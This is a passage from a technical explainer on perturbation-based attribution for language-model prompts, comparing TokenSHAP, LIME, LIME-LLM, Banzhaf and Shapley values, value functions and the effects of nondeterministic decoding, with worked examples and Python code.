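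In the worked example, the leave-one-out prompts have values of 0.2 (without "Sort"), 0.7 (without "list") and 0.6 (without "descending"), with a mean of 0.5. The scores are 1.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.45 for "Sort", −0.30 for "list" and −0.15 for "descending".

These scores always add up to zero, so some must be negative unless they are all zero. A negative score at this setting means only that a word matters less than average. For example, "list" has a negative score even though it supports the answer, since deleting it lowers the similarity by 0.3.

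Like leave-one-out, the method also handles repetition poorly. If a user asks for an answer in French in two separate sentences, both sentences would get the lowest score in the prompt. Random coalitions can correct this, because some of them leave out both sentences.

### What a few random coalitions add

Adding a few random coalitions can make the scores worse. With three units, a ratio of 0.6 allows four coalitions, so the method adds one random coalition to the three leave-one-out prompts. The table lists the raw scores for each of the three one-word prompts it might draw.

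| Extra coalition | "Sort" | "list" | "descending" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| "Sort" | 0.37 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| "list" | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| "descending" | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.27 |

Whether "list" ranks above "descending" depends on which extra coalition is sampled. A one-word prompt has a low value mainly because the other two words are missing, but the subtraction lowers the score of the word that is present. When "descending" is the extra coalition, its value of 0.1 lowers the average for prompts with "descending", which reduces that word's score, and the average for prompts without "list", which raises the score of "list".

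With more samples, these accidents cancel out. If every coalition is equally likely, about half the draws contain a given unit, and the standard error of a score is roughly 2σ/√m, where m is the number of coalitions and σ is the standard deviation of v(S). With a σ of 0.3, 400 coalitions give a standard error of about 0.03, regardless of the number of units. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) studied the same difference of means as a way to score training data. They proved that the number of coalitions needed to keep the largest error below a fixed limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. This is another reason to choose a number of coalitions instead of a ratio, which makes the number grow exponentially with the number of units.

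A linear fit gives a more precise estimate than the difference of means from the same model calls. With 20 coalitions drawn at random from the worked example, the difference of means has a standard error of about 0.14 for "list", whose Banzhaf value is only 0.175. The equal-weight linear fit from the LIME section estimates the same quantity with a standard error of about 0.03. The fit accounts for which other words are present in each prompt, while the difference of means treats their effects as noise.

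### Banzhaf values, not Shapley values

Wang and Jia proved that the difference of means approaches the Banzhaf value when every coalition is equally likely to be drawn. A word's Banzhaf value is the mean value of all coalitions with the word minus the mean value of all coalitions without it, and uniform draws estimate both means.

Wang and Jia proved that no distribution over coalitions would turn the result into a Shapley value. With three words, reproducing Shapley's weights for any one of them requires that a third of the coalitions containing it hold that word alone, a sixth pair it with one of the other words, a sixth pair it with the other, and a third hold all three. Of the coalitions without it, a third must be empty, a sixth must hold only one of the other words, a sixth only the other, and a third both. The first split makes each one-word coalition twice as likely as each two-word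 coalition, while the second makes it half as likely, so no distribution can satisfy both for every word.

Let p be the share of draws that contain any given word. The coalition {"Sort"} contains "Sort", so its probability must be p/3. It also lacks "list", so its probability must be (1 − p)/6. These are equal only if p is 1/3. The coalition {"Sort", "list"} contains "Sort", so its probability must be p/6, and it lacks "descending", so its probability must be (1 − p)/3. These are equal only if p is 2/3, so no value of p works for both coalitions.

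Estimating Shapley values correctly by sampling requires the model's responses to pairs of prompts, one with unit i and one without it. The notes *SHAP Computation* describe drawing a coalition S of the other units with a probability equal to its weight in the Shapley formula, and averaging v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over the draws. This is equivalent to choosing the size of S first, with every size equally likely, and then choosing its units.

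Chaudhary and colleagues use the difference of means, which they call a "tractable proxy" for the Shapley value, not the exact weighted formula. The AgentSHAP paper gives the exact formula, and its algorithm is written to compute the final scores from it. That formula requires the value of every coalition, but the algorithm normally runs only some of them, and the paper does not explain how to handle the missing values.

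The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ by 0.008 for each word in the worked example, but they differ more when many words affect the answer only in combination. If an answer requires ten particular words together, each word has a Shapley value of 0.1 and a Banzhaf value of 1/2⁹, or about 0.002.

TokenSHAP leaves out the empty prompt, so even a run over every other coalition may not give exact Banzhaf values. In the worked example, the seven non-empty coalitions give 0.542, 0.075 and 0.133, compared with Banzhaf values of 0.575, 0.175 and 0.225. The empty prompt has a value of 0, so leaving it out raises the average for prompts without a given word. In a prompt of 20 units, the empty prompt is one of more than half a million coalitions that lack a given unit, so leaving it out makes almost no difference.

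The adapted code on Hugging Face also departs from the Banzhaf value in how it samples coalitions. It first picks a size from 1 to n − 1, with every size equally likely, and then picks that many units at random. Words therefore tend to be present together, as they do in LIME's samples. In a prompt of 20 words, the random coalitions that contain a given word keep about 12 of the other 19 on average, and those that lack it keep about 7. Even a word with no effect gets a positive raw score, because the coalitions that contain it have about five more of the other words, which do have an effect. If the words contribute independently, this sampling also shrinks the differences between the scores by about a quarter but leaves the ranking unchanged. If the words interact, the ranking may change too.

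The adapted code can also count a leave-one-out prompt twice, because it labels these prompts differently from the random ones and so does not detect repeats. With three units and a ratio of 1, it fills seven places with the three leave-one-out prompts and four of the six coalitions that have one or two units. At least one prompt must therefore appear twice, and some one-unit prompts may be missing.

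The following function draws every coalition with equal probability and includes none of them twice. It returns the raw TokenSHAP scores along with the linear fit:

```python
import random
import numpy as np
from sklearn.feature_extraction.text import TfidfVectorizer
from sklearn.metrics.pairwise import cosine_similarity

def token_scores(units, ask, extra=0, seed=0):
    n, rng = len(units), random.Random(seed)
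    masks = {tuple(j != i for j in range(n)) for i in range(n)}
    while len(masks) < n + extra:
        mask = tuple(rng.random() < 0.5 for _ in range(n))
        if any(mask):
            masks.add(mask)
    masks = np.array(sorted(masks))
    prompts = [" ".join(units)]
    prompts += [" ".join(u for u, keep in zip(units, m) if keep) for m in masks]
    tfidf = TfidfVectorizer(token_pattern=r"\w+").fit_transform(
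        [ask(p) for p in prompts])
    v = cosine_similarity(tfidf[1:], tfidf[0]).ravel()
    raw = np.array([v[masks[:, i]].mean() - v[~masks[:, i]].mean()
                    for i in range(n)])
    X = np.column_stack([np.ones(len(masks)), masks])
    fit = np.linalg.lstsq(X, v, rcond=None)[0][1:]
    return masks, v, raw, fit
```

`ask` is a function that sends a prompt to the model and returns its response, and `extra` is the number of random coalitions, at most 2ⁿ − 1 − n. The `token_pattern` setting matters for short answers because scikit-learn's default ignores one-character words, such as the answer "7". The linear fit is useful only when there are clearly more coalitions than units, so the raw scores are the better choice at `extra=0`.

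The function also returns the coalitions and their values, which the user can reuse to estimate Shapley values by refitting the surrogate with the Shapley kernel from the LIME section. The only new model call is for the empty prompt, since the value of the full prompt is 1 by definition. This works well for short prompts. In long prompts, uniform draws nearly always keep about half the words, while the Shapley kernel gives the most weight to coalitions that keep almost none or almost all of them. It is then better to draw more of these very small and very large coalitions and adjust the weights to correct for the oversampling.

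### What normalising does to the scores

Horovicz and Goldshmidt normalise the scores to make them comparable across prompts and models, but give no formula in their paper. Chaudhary and colleagues, who build on their procedure, subtract the lowest score from all the scores and divide by the new total, so the results add up to 1. The adapted code on Hugging Face also subtracts the lowest score, but divides by the range, so the scores run from 0 to 1.

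| Calculation | "Sort" | "list" | "descending" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio zero, raw | 0.45 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Ratio zero, adding up to 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Ratio zero, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Seven coalitions, raw | 0.542 | 0.075 | 0.133 |
| Seven coalitions, adding up to 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.583 | 0.183 | 0.233 |

Both versions give the lowest-scoring word exactly zero, whatever its effect. "List" gets zero, although its Shapley value is 0.183 and deleting it lowers the similarity by 0.3. Running more coalitions does not change this, because some word always has the lowest score.

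Adding a word that has no effect on any response can also change the other words' normalised scores. Suppose "Please" is such a word and the prompt becomes "Please sort list descending". At a ratio of zero, "Please" has the lowest score, which is normalised to zero, while "list" rises from 0 to 0.20 and "Sort" falls from 0.83 to 0.53. The model depends on "Sort" and "list" just as much in both prompts, so comparing normalised scores across prompts can be misleading.

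The scores that add up to 1 are not shares of the total effect, so a score of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of the answer came from that word. Shapley values can be read that way when v(N) − v(∅) is 1, but these scores can't, because subtracting the minimum removes an unknown part of the effect. The paper's colour scheme can also be misread. It runs from blue to red "to distinguish positive and negative values", but no negative values remain once the lowest score has become zero. A blue word scored low in this prompt, but it may still have supported the answer.

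If the response stays the same whichever single unit is deleted, all the raw scores at a ratio of zero are equal, and dividing by the total or the range means dividing by zero. The adapted code then returns 0.5 for every word. A user who sees the same score for every word should check whether the responses changed.

Repeated words cause another problem in the adapted code. It scores each occurrence separately, but the function that returns scores by word keeps only the last occurrence's score. If a prompt contains "not" twice, the function returns only the second score, even though the first "not" might be the important one.

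For these reasons, it is best to report the raw scores, the number of coalitions and the leave-one-out values. Anyone who wants to colour the prompt by score can still normalise the scores.

### The original experiments

Horovicz and Goldshmidt's first experiment tested whether TokenSHAP gives low scores to irrelevant words. They took prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for training language models, and inserted random words at random positions. They compared TokenSHAP's scores with random scores and with scores from Llama 3, which they asked to judge the importance of each token after seeing a few examples. For each method, they subtracted the mean score of the inserted words from the mean score of the original words.

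| Method | Gap in mean score | Gap in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.017 | −0.017 |
| LLM rater | 0.019 | −0.001 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 | 0.011 |

TokenSHAP has the largest gap, but the random scores make the result hard to interpret. They contain no information about which words are original, so their gap should be close to zero, yet it is 0.017, about half of TokenSHAP's. This could be sampling noise or a result of how the experiment pooled or normalised scores from prompts of different lengths. The paper does not state the number of prompts, the sampling ratio, the model that TokenSHAP explained or a margin of error for the gaps.

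A randomly inserted word can also confuse a model and change its answer, in which case a faithful method should give the word a high score. Vitale and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests of FeatureSHAP by using only insertions that leave the output unchanged.

The experiment did not test leave-one-out as a separate method. Since TokenSHAP always runs the leave-one-out prompts, they may account for its whole advantage over random scores. The result is some evidence that deleting words and comparing responses can identify irrelevant words, but it does not show that random coalitions improve on single deletions.

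In the second experiment, Horovicz and Goldshmidt ran TokenSHAP on a set of prompts at sampling ratios from 0 to 1 and measured the cosine similarity between its scores and what they call the true Shapley values. They did this with and without requiring every run to include the leave-one-out prompts. According to their preprint, including them kept the similarity fairly stable even at ratios of 0 and 0.1. At about 0.2, the few additional coalitions could add noise without much gain in accuracy, as in the worked example, where one extra coalition changes the ranking. From 0.4 upwards, the results were more accurate than with leave-one-out prompts alone. Goldshmidt later described the result for leave-one-out prompts alone as a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values, although the experiment measured cosine similarity.

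A high cosine similarity is easy to reach when no score is negative. In the worked example, the normalised scores at a ratio of zero are 0.83, 0 and 0.17, and their cosine similarity to the Shapley values is 0.94, even though "list" scores zero. Giving all three words the same score reaches 0.88 without identifying which word matters. If the experiment compared normalised scores, individual words could have large errors even with a similarity of 92%. A rank correlation, or the largest error on any word, would be more informative.

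It is also unclear what the authors compared TokenSHAP against, because they say only that they computed the true values "comprehensively". If they used the Shapley formula, the experiment tested TokenSHAP against Shapley values. If they took the difference of means over every coalition, it tested only how quickly TokenSHAP approaches its own limit, which is close to the Banzhaf value. Computing either kind of value exactly requires every coalition, so the prompts must have been short, and the results may not hold for prompts of hundreds of words.

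Horovicz's tests of AgentSHAP, which scores tools instead of words, provide some further evidence about the approach. She ran it three times on nine prompts with three tools. The cosine similarity between runs averaged 0.945, and the expected tool always ranked first. In another test, she added four unrelated tools. The expected tool had a mean score of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the unrelated ones, and ranked first for six of seven prompts. These are easy cases, since an arithmetic question usually needs only the calculator.

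Another AgentSHAP test is partly circular. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered similarity to the original response by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. Horovicz takes this as confirmation that the scores reflect each tool's importance, but each drop is the removed tool's leave-one-out value, which was already used to compute its score. A more independent test would remove several tools together or measure the effect with a different value function.

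According to the abstract of the TokenSHAP paper, the method beats earlier ones on consistency, faithfulness to the model and agreement with people's judgements. The paper's two experiments compare TokenSHAP only with random scores and the LLM rater, not with LIME, which the paper discusses as related work. The paper reports no study in which people judged the scores. It also does not measure how much the scores vary between runs, although it lists this variation as a limitation.

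## Choosing how to remove text and how to score the answer

A user of LIME or TokenSHAP has to choose what to put in place of a removed word, how to turn the response into a number, and what to do when the model answers the same prompt differently each time. Each choice can change which word gets the highest score.

### Deletion and broken text

Deleting "good" from "The film was good" leaves "The film was", which isn't a complete sentence. If the model's response changes, the cause may be the loss of "good" or the odd text that remains. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) raised this problem for language models, arguing that erasing words can produce text unlike the training data, in which case a high score no longer shows that the word contributed. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) made a similar case against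 deleting single words and compared that approach with deleting whole sentences.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, removed between 10% and 50% of the tokens from sentences in film reviews and computed the probability a model assigned to each resulting text. They counted a text as abnormal if it was less probable than about 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing which tokens to remove.

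| What replaced the tokens | Abnormal texts, general-purpose Gemma 2B | Abnormal texts, Gemma 2B fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| An "unknown word" token | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| A mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Nothing, but hidden from the model's attention | 63–81% | 0% |
| Fluent text from another model | 1–11% | 0–2% |

The removal rule matters a great deal for the general-purpose model but hardly at all for the fine-tuned classifier. The general-purpose model assigns even lower probability to text with placeholders than to text with gaps, which is a good reason to replace LIME's default placeholder, "UNKWORDZ", with an empty string when explaining a chat model. However, the test covers only one small model, and improbable text doesn't always produce a misleading answer. People often send chat models clipped and ungrammatical prompts.

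Deletion disrupts the prompt less when the units are items in a list. Naudot and colleagues delete whole symptoms from a list of symptoms, which leaves the prompt grammatical. Chaudhary and colleagues write each table row as fields such as "age:50" and delete the entire field, since deleting only "50" would leave a label without a value.

### What a replacement adds

Filling the gap with a plausible word keeps the text fluent, but the score then depends on the new word as well as the old one. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was good" a 95% probability of being positive. The figures are invented:

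| "Good" becomes | Probability of positive | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| (deleted) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| "fine" | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| "bad" | 0.04 | 0.91 |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. The score of 0.10 shows what "good" adds compared with "fine", and the score of 0.91 shows what it adds compared with "bad". *Input marginalization* averages over all likely words instead of picking a single replacement, and weights each word by the probability that the language model BERT gives it in that position. If BERT gave "good" 30%, "fine" 20% and "bad" 50%, the average probability of a positive review would be 0.475, and "good" would also score 0.475.

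Fluent replacement has another drawback when a prompt repeats information. If the rest of the prompt makes the missing word obvious, the model that fills the gap will put back the same word or a synonym. The response then stays the same, and the word scores close to zero even if the answer depends heavily on that information.

### LIME-LLM

LIME-LLM, the gap-filling method of Mihaila and colleagues, works as follows:

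1. Draw a mask that marks which words to keep.
2. Ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, to fill the gaps and copy the remaining words exactly.
3. Run the classifier on the new text.
4. Repeat until there are 20 texts, and fit LIME's linear surrogate to the results.

Each mask maps to exactly one text. This rule is meant to avoid a problem with LLiMe, an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase freely. A free paraphrase can change the grammar, tone and vocabulary at once, so the surrogate cannot separate their effects.

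Ten of the 20 texts use *neutral infilling*, which prompts a language model for words that preserve the classifier's original label. The other ten use *boundary infilling*, which prompts it for words that push the text towards a different label. Language models tend to choose near-synonyms here, such as "poor" for "terrible", so the prompt forbids synonyms for important words.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three datasets: SST-2 (film-review sentences), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). They compared the scores with human *rationales*, the words people mark as the reason for a label. They measured agreement with ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

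| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest figure on all three datasets, ahead even of Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. According to the paper's abstract, this is a new benchmark for explaining black-box language classifiers.

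LIME's figures look wrong, however. The paper attributes LIME's result on CoLA to broken samples that "provide no signal", but a method with no signal would score about 0.5. LIME scored 0.255, which means it ranked the marked words below the unmarked ones about three times out of four. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. Broken text is also an unlikely cause because Partition SHAP, which the paper says also deletes tokens, scores 0.544.

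One possible cause is that the comparison used the default setting in LIME's text library, which explains the class numbered 1. In the usual versions of these datasets, class 1 is "acceptable" in CoLA, "normal" in HateXplain and "positive" in SST-2. The CoLA and HateXplain test items all belonged to other classes, and half the SST-2 items were negative. If the comparison used the default, LIME's rankings would be reversed on the first two datasets and close to chance on the third, which is the pattern in the table. The reported improvement of 34% to 135% over LIME is therefore weak evidence for fluent replacement. The comparison with Partition SHAP is more informative, but with 50 items per dataset, a gap of 0.054 on CoLA could be due to chance.

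Even a reliable gap would show only that LIME-LLM's scores are more *plausible*, meaning closer to what people think should matter. *Faithfulness* is how well the scores match what changes the model's output. If a classifier had learned to flag posts by their punctuation, a faithful method would give the punctuation high scores, and the method's ROC-AUC would fall because people wouldn't mark punctuation as hateful.

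The source of the rationales for SST-2 and CoLA is also unclear. The main text describes two people labelling the test items independently, but according to an appendix, a language model generated the rationales and two people verified a subset of them. Annotators who start from a model's suggestions may agree with it more than they would have on their own.

LIME-LLM may also be biased towards the words people expect to matter. For boundary infilling, it is more likely to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and then prompts a language model to write a text with the opposite label. The surrogate is therefore fitted to examples in which the label changes mostly when those words are missing. The instruction can also make an unimportant word look important. If the masked word in "The film was good" is "was", the language model can write "wasn't", and "was"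 will appear to have made the review positive.

The scores also depend on which model fills the gaps. On SST-2, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.681 to 0.578. Some models may also refuse the task. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because of safety filters. And 20 samples are few for a linear fit, since a 20-word sentence has 21 coefficients, including the intercept. Mihaila and colleagues have not tested LIME-LLM on long texts or generative models.

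Nobody has shown that fluent replacement is generally more faithful than deletion, so a user can run both and see which tokens score high under both. A comparison of two attribution methods should use the same removal rule for each. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same advice for tests of faithfulness, because their results also depend on the removal rule.

### How similarity scores can mislead

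TokenSHAP's default value function measures how many words two answers share, and its successors compare embeddings. Both methods can give a high value to an answer that contradicts the original. In an invented example, the prompt is "Repeat the wording of the question. Engineers repaired the bridge in May. Is the bridge safe for trucks?" and the model answers, "The bridge is safe for trucks."

Without the first sentence, the model answers, "Lorries can cross without danger", which means the same thing. Without the second, it answers, "The bridge is not safe for trucks." Someone who wants to know why the model answers that the bridge is safe needs a high score for the repair sentence and a low one for the instruction about wording.

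With TF-IDF, the opposite happens. The paraphrase shares no words with the original, so its similarity is 0. The contradiction repeats all six of the original's words and adds only "not", so its similarity is 0.88 with scikit-learn's default formula and these three answers as the collection. The leave-one-out scores are 1 for the wording instruction and 0.12 for the repair.

Embeddings handle the paraphrase better but often miss the negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and a negation of it. Nine embedding models gave the paraphrase a similarity between 0.82 and 0.95, and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight models scored the negation as closer, and the ninth scored the two equally.

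Cao also tested embedding models on a large set of sentence pairs. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models placed the original closer to the paraphrase than to its negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated as roughly similar, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time. Embedding similarity can therefore be used to check whether an answer is still on the same topic, but it is much less reliable for checking whether the answer still reaches the same conclusion.

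The table adds three value functions that use the model's probabilities. For embeddings, it uses the similarities from one of Cao's nine models, 0.89 for a paraphrase and 0.94 for a negation. For the last two rows, suppose the probability of a "safe" verdict, rather than "not safe", is 95% with the full prompt, 94% without the wording instruction and 10% without the repair.

| Value function | Leave-one-out score, wording | Leave-one-out score, repair |
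|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF similarity | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Log probability of the original answer | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Log odds of "safe" against "not safe" | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Similarity of the verdict probabilities | 0.00 | 0.62 |

Only the last two give the repair the higher score. The first three measure changes in the wording rather than the verdict, and they correctly score the wording instruction higher because it has the largest effect on the wording.

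### Using the model's probabilities

The log probability of the original answer, introduced in the LIME section, also depends on the exact words. In the bridge example, removing the wording instruction lowers it by 4.0 because "Lorries" becomes the more likely wording, even though the model's verdict stays the same.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that re-scoring the old answer shows what made that text probable, while generating a new answer shows what the model would have written instead. Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores should state what quantity the scores explain, what is held fixed, which output the scores explain, how the model generates that output, and which parts of the input can receive a score.

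When the answer is held fixed, the model predicts each answer token from the earlier ones as well as the question. If an answer names Paris five times, deleting "France" from the question may greatly lower the probability of the first "Paris" but hardly affect the other four, because the first one makes them easy to predict. A low score for the later tokens therefore doesn't mean that the question was unimportant.

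This mistake is easier to make with methods that also score the answer's own earlier tokens. Nguyen found that, on 120 short questions, those tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for concluding from such figures that the prompt had little influence.

Using log probabilities instead of probabilities can also change how units are ranked. In Nguyen's experiment with Integrated Gradients, the two rankings of prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.47. Leave-one-out ranks the units identically either way because it compares each altered prompt with the same full prompt, but LIME and Shapley values average over many prompts, so their rankings can change.

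When a question has two competing answers, the best value function is often the log odds:

$$v(S)=\log p(\text{answer A}\mid x_S)-\log p(\text{answer B}\mid x_S)$$

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a contrast of this kind, between the model's chosen label and its runner-up. Anything that raises the probability of both answers by the same factor cancels out. Using the contrast solves the problem in Valencia-Clavijo's anchoring experiments, where a number could raise the probability of every answer without changing the estimate.

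For a task with a fixed set of labels, the value can depend on all the label probabilities at once. Chaudhary and colleagues do this in TabSHAP. They read the model's ten most likely next tokens, add up the probabilities of spellings that mean the same label, such as "Yes" and "yes", and rescale the totals to add up to 1. They then compare the label distribution for the full row, P, with the one for the shortened row, Q:

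$$v(S)=1-\frac{\text{JSD}(P,Q)}{\ln 2},\qquad \text{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The value is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no label in common.

This value function detects changes in confidence that leave the predicted label the same, and paraphrasing does not affect it. But it does not show the direction of a change. Suppose the full row gives "Yes" a probability of 70%. Deleting one field raises it to 90%, and deleting another lowers it to 45%, which changes the prediction to "No". The value is 0.95 in both cases, so the two fields get the same leave-one-out score although deleting them changes the probability in opposite directions. With only two labels, the probability of "Yes" contains the same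 information and also shows the direction. The divergence is more useful when there are three or more labels and no single one is of special interest.

The rescaling step can also hide a failure. If a badly shortened prompt gives "Yes" 2% and "No" 1%, with the other 97% going to unrelated words, the rescaled probabilities are 67% and 33%. The model has stopped answering the question, but the value function scores it as a fairly confident "Yes". Recording the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" before rescaling helps identify coalitions where it is small and the score may be unreliable.

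### When the same prompt gives different answers

Most chat models pick their tokens partly at random. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token. This removes most of the variation between runs, but not all. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers.

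*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the main reason the same prompt can produce different answers. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. One different token can then change the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers once it used software that gives the same result for every batch size.

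Log probabilities vary between runs for the same reason. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. So small differences between scores may be noise even if the user never generates any text.

Temperature 0 isn't always available either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, and according to *M-GATE* (2026), some reasoning models reject a temperature of 0. Also, if an application runs at temperature 1, scores computed at temperature 0 explain answers that its users may rarely see.

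Naudot and colleagues examined how this randomness affects the axioms behind the Shapley value. They compared four methods. The first computes exact Shapley values but queries the model again every time it needs a coalition's value. The second stores, or *caches*, the first response to each coalition and reuses it. The third moves a window along the prompt, computes Shapley values for the units inside it while keeping everything outside it, and averages each unit's scores over all the windows that contain it. The fourth is leave-one-out.

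| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls for 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh responses | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley, cached responses | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of 3 units | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

A prompt with two units, A and B, shows why efficiency fails with fresh responses, so that the scores no longer add up to the total gain:

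$$\phi_A=\tfrac12[v(A)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(AB)-v(B)]$$
$$\phi_B=\tfrac12[v(B)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(AB)-v(A)]$$

When the two scores are added, v(A) and v(B) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Suppose the empty prompt has a value of 0, the full prompt 1 and B alone 0.3. If A alone gets 0.6 the first time and 0.4 the second, the scores are 0.65 and 0.45, which add up to 1.10. With a cache, A gets 0.6 both times, the scores are 0.65 and 0.35, and the sum is 1.

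The sliding window fails symmetry because a unit's score depends on its neighbours and on its position in the prompt. The example in Naudot and colleagues' proof omits the units outside the window, although their algorithm keeps them. Following the algorithm gives the four units scores of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The proof's conclusion still holds, because two interchangeable units get different scores (1 and 0.75) and the four scores add up to 3.25 instead of the required 2.

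The "yes" entries are weaker guarantees than they seem. If the model's answers vary randomly, even a useless word will change the observed value a little, so the null-player axiom does not apply to it and its score will not be exactly zero. Caching doesn't fix this, because the prompts with and without the word still get separate random answers. The cached scores are consistent with one set of answers, but another set would produce different scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem less random than it is.

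They tested the four methods with GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2, on lists of 4 to 10 symptoms. They measured the cosine similarity between each method's scores and those of Shapley with fresh responses. Shapley with cached responses matched most consistently, the similarity for leave-one-out fluctuated with the number of symptoms, and a window of three units was in between. Running time grew exponentially for both Shapley versions and roughly linearly for the other two methods.

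This supports caching, which for ten units gives nearly the same scores with a tenth of the calls. It is weaker evidence about accuracy because the reference scores also contain random noise, the study used only one model, and the temperature of 0.2 left little randomness in the outputs.

A better way to reduce the noise is to run each coalition several times, average its values and cache the average. The scores then add up correctly and vary less. Whether the repeats are worth their cost depends on the method. LIME and TokenSHAP with random coalitions have a choice between repeating old coalitions and running new ones. For B model calls, with k calls per coalition, the variance of TokenSHAP's difference of means is roughly proportional to

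$$\frac{k\,\sigma_c^2+\sigma_r^2}{B}$$

where σ_c is the spread of the average value between coalitions and σ_r is the spread between repeated answers to the same prompt. This is smallest at k = 1, so new coalitions are the better use of the budget. Leave-one-out has only one prompt per unit, so repeating those prompts is the only way to reduce its noise.

### Comparing distributions of answers

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, treat the randomness as part of what they want to explain. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, asks whether changing a word shifts the whole range of answers by more than chance would:

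1. Sample 40 answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace one word with a close synonym, which GPT-4 supplies, and sample 40 more.
3. Convert all the answers to embeddings.
4. Compute the *energy distance*, which is twice the average distance between answers from different groups, minus the average distance within each group.
5. Shuffle the 80 answers into two random groups 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an energy distance at least as large as the real one.

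The energy distance is the word's score, and the p-value shows how easily random variation could have produced it. LIME and TokenSHAP provide no comparable measure by default. In one of the paper's examples, a clinical note about a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, but a heat map without p-values would have coloured them as the most important.

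Scores from replacing a word with a synonym don't mean the same thing as scores from deleting it. In "Sort list descending", replacing "descending" with "decreasing" should change nothing, so the word would score close to zero. Deleting it would probably change the answer. Synonyms are useful for testing whether a model is sensitive to the phrasing of a contract or a medical note, but they don't show which information it used. The framework accepts any change to the prompt, so a user can delete the word in step 2 and keep the statistical test.

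The test takes 2,040 model calls for a prompt of 50 different words with one synonym each. Because each word is tested separately, two or three would appear significant by chance alone at the usual threshold of 0.05. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.001. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002, so the user also needs more shuffles. The method can also miss an added or dropped "not" because it compares embeddings.

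Rauba and colleagues also compared seven models and found that they ranked the words very differently. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest between any two models was 0.44. They interpret this as a real difference between the models, but random noise would also lower the correlations. Comparing two runs of the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

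### Matching the choices to the task

The right value function depends mainly on whether the user can see the model's probabilities and whether the answer comes down to a verdict.

| Access | Question | Value function | Random decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Why this label or verdict? | Log odds against the main alternative | No sampling needed |
| Probabilities | What shifts the model among many labels? | Divergence between label distributions | No sampling needed |
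| Probabilities | Why this exact text? | Log probability of the original answer | No sampling needed |
| Text only | Why this label or verdict? | Share of answers with the same verdict | Several answers per coalition for leave-one-out, one for random coalitions |
| Text only | What shapes a long answer? | Embedding similarity | As above, with a check for reversed conclusions |
| Text only | Does the phrasing matter? | Energy distance between sets of answers | 40 or so answers per prompt |

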